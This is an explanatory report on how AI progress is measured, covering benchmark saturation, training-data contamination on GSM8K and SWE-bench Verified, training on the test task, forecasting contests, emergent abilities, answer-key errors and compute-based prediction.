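Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". In his view, even a test that models ace on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also thinks careful work can still delay saturation. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023, took about two years to saturate, and it outlasted several mathematics tests that reasoning models saturated at once when they arrived.

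A full score can also reflect real mastery, and there is some evidence of this for Tier 4. When the test came out, models had solved only three problems, relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

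The date a test saturates is also useful for checking forecasts. In September 2025 Naskręcki predicted that AI would saturate Tier 4 in two to three years, but it took one. While GPT-5.4 Pro still held the record, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the team behind FrontierMath expected FrontierMath to saturate in the next year or two. Saturation is a clear event, so anyone can now see that both forecasts were too slow for Tier 4. But a series of such dates is not a trend, because it shows when models saturated each test but not how much the tests differed in difficulty.

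The podcast's host raised a harder objection. If a test takes six months to build and models improve quickly, they may saturate it before anyone can use it. Burnham suggested releasing a few hard questions early and dropping the project if models solve them. His colleague Tom Adamczewski has tried another approach with MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks a model to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The programs can range from ten lines to millions, so the makers can keep raising the difficulty without changing the type of task. This is closer to what a forecaster wants than most benchmarks are, but Adamczewski said that models had saturated many of his early tasks before the benchmark came out.

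Burnham's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that benchmark makers can no longer rely on tasks that are text-only, quick to do, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts. They have to give up at least one of these properties, which he accepts will take more time and money. The Erdős problems give up the requirement that tasks be within experts' reach. Testing models on them is also expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five solutions at a cost of more than $220,000. Part of the difficulty is writing the proofs in Lean rather than discovering the mathematics. Epoch AI notes that an AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

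### Compute has no top mark, but it can stall

Training compute doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, but its growth can run out. Besides money and chips, larger training runs need electricity and buildings, which a company can't add as quickly as it can start a new experiment. Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* predict that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2, a giant site in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. They also predict that growth will return to its earlier trend soon afterwards. Training compute can still rise during the pause, since developers can train for longer or across several sites, but a fivefold increase every year will be harder to sustain.

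Once a model scores 97.6% on a benchmark, its successor may be far better but can barely raise the score. If training compute stopped growing, a flat line would correctly show that developers were using no more of it. The line would be misleading only as a guide to capability, because better algorithms could keep improving the models.

A long enough pause in compute growth could also leave compute unable to separate the leading models. While compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error in an outsider's estimate hardly matters over a decade. But if several companies spent a year or two training on sites of similar size, the same error could hide every difference between them. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, this would be stagnation rather than saturation, because the models would be tied without a ceiling above them. Compute would separate them again once one company completed a much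 larger run.

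## GSM8K, SWE-bench Verified and contaminated scores

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which contains the questions and answers of many benchmarks. This contamination can raise a model's score without a matching gain in skill, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether this has happened.

### How a score rises without the skill

Exact copies of benchmark questions reach the training data in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web-scale text for these questions and found that some test makers had taken them from the internet. In other cases, online quizzes had borrowed questions from a benchmark, or blogs and research papers had printed a few as examples. Most contaminated entries included both the question and the answer.

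Reworded copies of test questions are harder to catch than exact copies, because developers usually filter their data by looking for long runs of matching text. A developer can also train a model on thousands of questions in the style of a test without using any from the test itself.

Models that can use tools may look up the answer during the test. The coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects, whose later history contains the human-written solution. Epoch AI deletes this history and cuts off network access when it runs the test, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

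### New problems for an old test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95%, and many researchers suspected that some models had been trained on the questions. To test this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

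Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the two sets are equally hard. Each GSM1k writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. In 15 minutes, human solvers finished an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier.

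| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The standard error of these changes is at most about two points, so the largest drops are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the size of a drop depended on the prompt. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost only 2.3 points, while one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro went from losing half a point to losing 3.5. The pattern across families was steadier, with nearly every Phi and Mistral model doing worse on the new problems.

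Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of memorisation. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training, so they calculated, for each GSM8K test question,

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where c is the number of characters and each p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the question. Models with higher values tended to drop further on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

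Memorisation was probably only part of the reason scores dropped, because some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual steps of reasoning, which may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems without exposing it to the problems themselves. The Llemma models' published training data included a few GSM8K questions, but their scores hardly dropped. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

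The strongest models' scores barely dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone. Even the models with large drops had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, a small model, lost about six points but still solved just over half of the new problems.

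### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

School arithmetic was easy for the best models of 2024, so leaked answers could add little to their scores. SWE-bench Verified was harder. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Each task gives a model a bug report and the code of an open-source Python project from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

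Brand and Denain (2025) rated the benchmark's risk of contamination as high in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI. All the tasks come from 12 popular public projects, with nearly half from the web framework Django, and half the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. AI developers train models on public code, so they had probably trained on the fixes for these bugs too.

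Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first. GPT-4o scored 33.2% at best and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70.2%, each running with software that suited the model well. With different software, GPT-4o scored 23%. Progress then slowed, and the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the test.

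OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the hidden tests required details of the code that a correct solution need not share. For example, one task's tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. Another 26 tasks had tests for features that the task description never mentioned, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

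The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed, so it can't be taken as the error rate for the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the full 500, more than the 5% to 10% Brand and Denain had estimated.

The flawed tasks also helped expose contamination, since a model that passes an unfair test may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

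OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to elicit details they could only have memorized. All three had seen at least some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a fix, including line numbers, when the prompt identified the task only by its ID. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

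OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so its probe doesn't show how many points the leaks added. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect by removing the tasks it identified as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading entries fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a score of 80% to about 71%. The drops were below 10% on tasks that take a person less than an hour and above 20% on tasks that take one to four hours. This fits the GSM1k result, in that a leaked answer helps most when the model couldn't have found it unaided. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder benchmark of the same kind, scores fell by up to 55.9%.

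Some researchers think contamination has little effect on SWE-bench scores. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's difficulty and the date of the repair. If models were mostly recalling repairs they had seen, they should have done better on older ones, which had been public for longer. But that evidence comes from the much weaker models of 2023. Later work by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 53% on code from outside the benchmark.

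If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the model's system card. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of the flawed tasks. The score is hard to interpret because the model may have remembered the answers or correctly guessed the missing details, as a good programmer who knows the project sometimes can.

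The improvement looks real. According to the same notes, Mythos Preview stayed ahead however strictly Anthropic screened out tasks it might have memorised, and its lead was larger on SWE-bench Pro, at 77.8% to 53.4%.

### Reworded questions

Removing the leaked questions may not remove the benefit of having trained on them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", texts that are worded differently from a test question but would still teach a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

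Many of these overlaps are hard to call cheating. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this. Flattening a list is a common exercise, and a model that learned how to do it from the training data has learned some programming.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark for which they had found no duplicates. They split its 250 problems in half and wrote four reworded versions of each problem in one half. They put these 500 texts into a set of 10,000 training examples, which gave each reworded problem four duplicates per 10,000 examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP. They trained three models on this mixture and, for comparison, on clean data.

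The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the problems with duplicates, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark, which had no duplicates. Estimates of how much contamination raises scores could therefore be too low if, like *BenchChecker*'s, they only remove the leaked questions.

It is less clear whether the models had learned something useful. In a related experiment with heavier exposure, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR and nothing on a similar benchmark of detective stories. But it scored close to chance on the detective stories throughout, so that test could have missed a real improvement. Exposure to reworded MBPP problems did raise Olmo 3's score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude only that benchmark gains are partly shallow.

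Some developers now search training data for reworded copies of test items as well as exact ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for matching text, near-matches and similar meaning.

### Training on the test task

A developer who removed every copy could still prepare a model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters, using 56 open models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into the main training run. They then fitted this equation:

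A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its training compute and r is the score from random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above r once log C passes cₑ, and α sets how fast it rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

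Next they gave all 56 models the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

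Leaked answers don't seem to explain the original gap. Researchers usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which of several answers a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage when tested this way, but they led by 11 to 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as options A to D. Models that had memorised the answers should have led in both formats, so the newer ones were mainly better at the multiple-choice format.

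Test preparation also distorts estimates of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve of the best score available at each level of compute, first for the older models alone and then for all 56. The area between the two curves represents progress since November 2023, and it was about one-sixth as large after the extra training. Inferring better algorithms from higher benchmark scores at equal compute therefore counts test preparation as an algorithmic advance. This also inflates estimates of effective compute, which multiply training compute by the gain from better algorithms.

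This doesn't mean that five-sixths of algorithmic progress was an illusion. The area measures score, not compute saved, and the main result covers only two benchmarks and no model above 70 billion parameters. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems also teaches a model mathematics, so the adjustment may remove some real improvement along with the effect of familiarity with the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as misconduct. They compare it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and their remedy is to give it to every model.

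### Rankings, levels and trends

The evidence suggests that contamination often affected models' scores unevenly, so it could distort the ranking and the trend as well as the levels. If it had added ten points to every model's score, only the levels would have been wrong.

Some rankings did change. In Zhang and colleagues' standard set-up, Math-Shepherd, with only 7 billion parameters, beat Claude 3 Opus by more than two points on GSM8K but lost to it by seven on GSM1k. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 models scored clearly higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but that all three families performed about equally once they were fine-tuned on the same task data.

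Contamination on SWE-bench Verified mostly distorted the level of scores rather than their trend. An error of up to nine points could easily reorder models with similar scores, but it can't account for a rise from 33% to 81%. OpenAI found contamination in models from all three developers it tested, which also limits the distortion in comparisons between them.

Long-range forecasters need trends most, and the GSM8K and MMLU results are the most troubling on that point. Newer models had been trained more for the tests than older ones, so the trend in scores overstates how fast models improved. A forecaster who extends that trend also assumes that training for the tests will keep increasing at the same rate.

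### Can anyone cheat on a FLOP count?

Training compute is much less vulnerable to contamination than benchmark scores are, because leaked test questions don't inflate the count of operations. Developers could raise the count by running wasted operations, but they would have to pay for them. This advantage depends on developers disclosing their compute, which many no longer do.

Test preparation barely changes a model's training compute, even when it raises scores substantially. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the older models on a single pass through about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems, their GSM8K scores rose by an average of 22 points. For a model already trained on two trillion tokens, that practice would add 0.01% to its training compute. Forecasts that use past scores to predict how well models will perform with a given amount of compute are therefore still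 affected by test preparation.

The same experiments also support using compute to predict performance. Before any extra practice, a simple curve relating compute to MMLU scores explained 63% of the variation among the older models. After all of them had trained on 64,000 practice questions, it explained 95%. Differences in preparation had therefore caused much of the variation that compute didn't originally explain.

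## The MATH forecasting contest and scores near the floor or ceiling

Contaminated scores overstate what a model can do, but scores on a very hard test can stay near zero even while models improve a good deal. Forecasters faced this problem in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks up to four years ahead.

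The contest took place on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had created. The other three were a video-recognition test, a test of image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them, and MMLU. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

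The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was a lot. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% for June 2022, so models had made about four years of expected progress in one. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video test and somewhat slower on the altered pictures.

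The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on the day the question closed. Until then the record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, and Eli Lifland, a contestant, complained about this in a comment. But Lifland also thought 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile on MATH even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the shape of the distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that prediction.

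He concluded that progress had surprised even capable forecasters, and that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted it less accurately. He had no registered predictions from researchers and based the second claim on his own reaction to the forecasts and some conversations, including one with a person who had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

A year later, Steinhardt partly changed his mind. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored predictions for June 2023, when the MATH record was 69.6%. That result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had registered, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark. Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right this time but missed on MMLU again. AI experts who made formal forecasts now looked better than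 generalists.

Forecasts for MATH improved once its score had reached the middle of the range, as one would expect if being near the floor had caused the earlier errors. MMLU doesn't fit this explanation, because Hypermind's forecasts for it were too low two years running even though GPT-3 had already scored well above the guessing level in 2020.

### Did later forecasters still guess too low?

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened.

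| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. The same people overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply cautious about technology.

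Forecasters did much better in the survey for 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
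| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is good calibration for questions of this kind.

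It isn't clear that forecasters in general had improved. The AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People with such views would have done well in 2021 too. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was well below the final score, as the forecasts for MATH had been, and the median of later forecasts was slightly too high.

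Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified erred in the other direction and were too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, also overestimated progress on this benchmark. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

Nobody can score the 2026 survey until the year ends. AI Futures Project, which helped design it, judged the 2025 forecasts "about right on benchmarks" in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Early signs for 2026 suggest that forecasters have again underestimated progress, at least on METR's time horizons. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*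 (2026) likewise reports faster progress in coding than its forecasters had expected. Two of them shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

These forecasters expected slower progress than they got. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring, experts predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December. A time horizon has no maximum, so the shape of a percentage scale can't explain their error.

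### Why a score near zero gives little warning

Scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. A common formula for such a curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where s is the score and x is the model's ability on some scale. Suppose ability starts at −4.6 and rises by 2 units a year. The score goes from 1% to 7%, then to 35%, 80% and 97%. Ability has grown by the same amount each year, but the score has gained 6 points, then 28, then 45, then 17. Someone who has seen only the first gain has little reason to expect the second.

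Knowing that the curve is S-shaped is of limited help. Curves of very different steepness all look flat near zero, so a forecaster can't tell from a few low scores which one the models are on. Some respondents to the AI Digest's survey reasoned from the S-curve. They thought SWE-bench Verified was on the steep part and expected scores to approach the maximum quickly, and their forecasts were too high.

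The curve has this shape partly because hard problems take many steps, and a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong. If a problem needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
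| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose reliability on each step rises from 50% to 70% has improved a lot, but its score on a test of multi-step problems would barely change. A later rise from 90% to 99% would take it from failing most of the problems to solving nearly all of them.

The formula also makes MATH's jump look less dramatic than a sevenfold rise in the score. If every problem took ten independent steps, scores of 6.9% and 50.3% would correspond to a reliability of about 77% and 93% per step. That is still a big improvement, since it cuts the error rate per step by more than two-thirds. Part of the June 2022 jump also had nothing to do with the scale used to measure progress. Google had trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and outsiders could not have predicted from any measure of earlier models when somebody would do that.

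Forecasters could at least have allowed for a jump in scores. A reader of Steinhardt's first post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. The reader thought that, with so few models tested on MATH, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

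Model size would have been no better a guide. MATH's creators, like everyone else, were extrapolating from scores near the floor. They had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to need better algorithms as well as scale.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a well-known argument about sudden jumps from the floor. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

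In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³ FLOP. On a vocabulary test called Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers suspected the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and about eight times the compute. A forecaster who knew every model's compute exactly would still not have known when to expect these abilities.

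Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities seem to emerge suddenly because of how answers are scored. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p^L, as in the ten-step example. Steady growth in p then looks like a sudden leap in accuracy, especially for longer answers.

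Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the models showed the familiar leap on answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens must be changed to correct an answer, the leap became a smooth improvement. The researchers also wrote many more test questions so they could measure very low accuracies, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. It had looked incapable partly because the original tests had too few questions to detect its rare successes.

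Their review of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, supported the same conclusion. More than 92% of the abilities researchers had listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing marks for multiple choice.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look like emergence. On six of their tasks, they found that the model's loss on the correct answers improved while its score stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on simple classification tasks, which don't require several correct steps.

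The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) replies to Schaeffer and colleagues by questioning whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. Someone who answers 9,412 when the sum is 1,412 has only one digit wrong but is off by 8,000. The survey also cites tasks, including modular arithmetic, where the jump remains after the scoring is changed.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and compared each model's prediction loss with its results on 12 tests. On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart when Du and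 colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, another smooth measure, did improve before the threshold, but they note that it can improve without any gain on the task.

The arithmetic experiment showed that some famous leaps came from how researchers scored the answers, but not whether all of them did or when forecasters should expect the next one. Customers often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in accuracy matters to them even if the underlying performance improved smoothly.

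Work from both sides lets forecasters track a smoother quantity if one moves while the score is stuck at zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) does this within single training runs by picking a smooth measure, fitting a power law to the early part of the run and projecting the rest. In the later stage of training, forecasts across a nearly twofold increase in compute were off by an average of 3.8% of the measure's range. But the method requires access to partly trained models, which outsiders seldom have for the leading ones, and a forecast across one doubling of compute covers far less than a forecast of the next decade.

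### Wrong answer keys at the top of the scale

Near the ceiling, the test's own mistakes start to matter. If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model with true accuracy a never happens to give one of those wrong answers, its score is

(1 − e) × a

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time scores about 94.1%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time scores 94.9%. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only one-seventh lower, because most of the answers marked wrong are actually right. Hernandez and Brown observed that five points near the ceiling can represent enormous progress, but this holds only if the answer key is very accurate.

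Wrong answer keys also distort S-curve forecasts, which usually assume a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI considered whether flawed tasks explained why SWE-bench Verified scores ended 2025 below the forecast, but thought it unlikely because too few tasks seemed flawed. OpenAI's audit found more flawed tasks, which makes the explanation more plausible, although Claude Mythos Preview's later score shows that the flaws did not set a hard limit.

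Easy questions can contain mistakes too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google benchmark of questions meant to be easy enough for almost anyone to answer. The team audited 251 groups of related questions that had passed a check with human volunteers, and threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

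### Humanity's First Exam

The exam has 544 questions. Some require a model to count the mugs without steam in a photograph, or to name the colours of letters in a neon sign. Others require it to do simple sums, reorder a string of letters, or follow an instruction to avoid something. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four that test the same skill but differ in small ways, such as names or layout.

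The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, which left little room for higher scores. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

They ran every question six times. If the model was right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

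C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right five times out of six gets 5/15, or only a third of the credit for that question. The four results in a group are then multiplied together.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
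| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Although compounding hides progress when scores are near zero, it widens the gaps between models scoring near 100%. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right.

These results also test the ten-step formula, which assumes that successes are independent. If that were true here, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of 16 correct answers would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, and Opus 5.5's would be about 23%. Both did far better, because a model's failures cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Real ten-step problems may behave the same way, so p¹⁰ is best read as an illustration.

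The scores also don't measure how reliable AI is on easy tasks in general, because the test includes only questions that at least one model on a panel had failed. Volunteers working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they answered each one only once, so there is no human figure for consistency. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

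Requiring consistent answers is an easy way for forecasters to get more use out of a test whose scores are near the ceiling, but it may not work for long. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the stricter measure, and its successor scored 92.4%. An even stricter rule, such as requiring 100 correct answers in a row, would lower the scores again but wouldn't make them comparable with those on any other benchmark.

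### How well compute predicts scores

A forecaster who relies on compute still has to convert it into some measure of ability. Several researchers have tested how well that works by setting aside the newer or larger models' results and predicting them from the rest.

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), he found that compute could predict the average over many tasks but not the score on an individual task. This fits the history of emergent abilities, in which scores on different tasks jump at different points, so their average rises gradually.

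Pimpale and colleagues compared compute with something even easier to look up, the model's release date. They took 38 models and six benchmarks, fitted S-curves to the older models and predicted the newer ones. They also tried predicting an intermediate measure first and then the score. One such measure was a model's Elo rating, which comes from users choosing between two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is a single number that summarises a model's results across benchmarks. For the leading models, the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) were these:

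| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Among the leading models, release date predicted scores about as well as compute with the direct method and better with the other two. A later date usually means both more compute and better algorithms, and compute measures only the first. When Pimpale and colleagues looked at all 38 models, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. Companies release small and large models in the same month, so release date doesn't distinguish between them.

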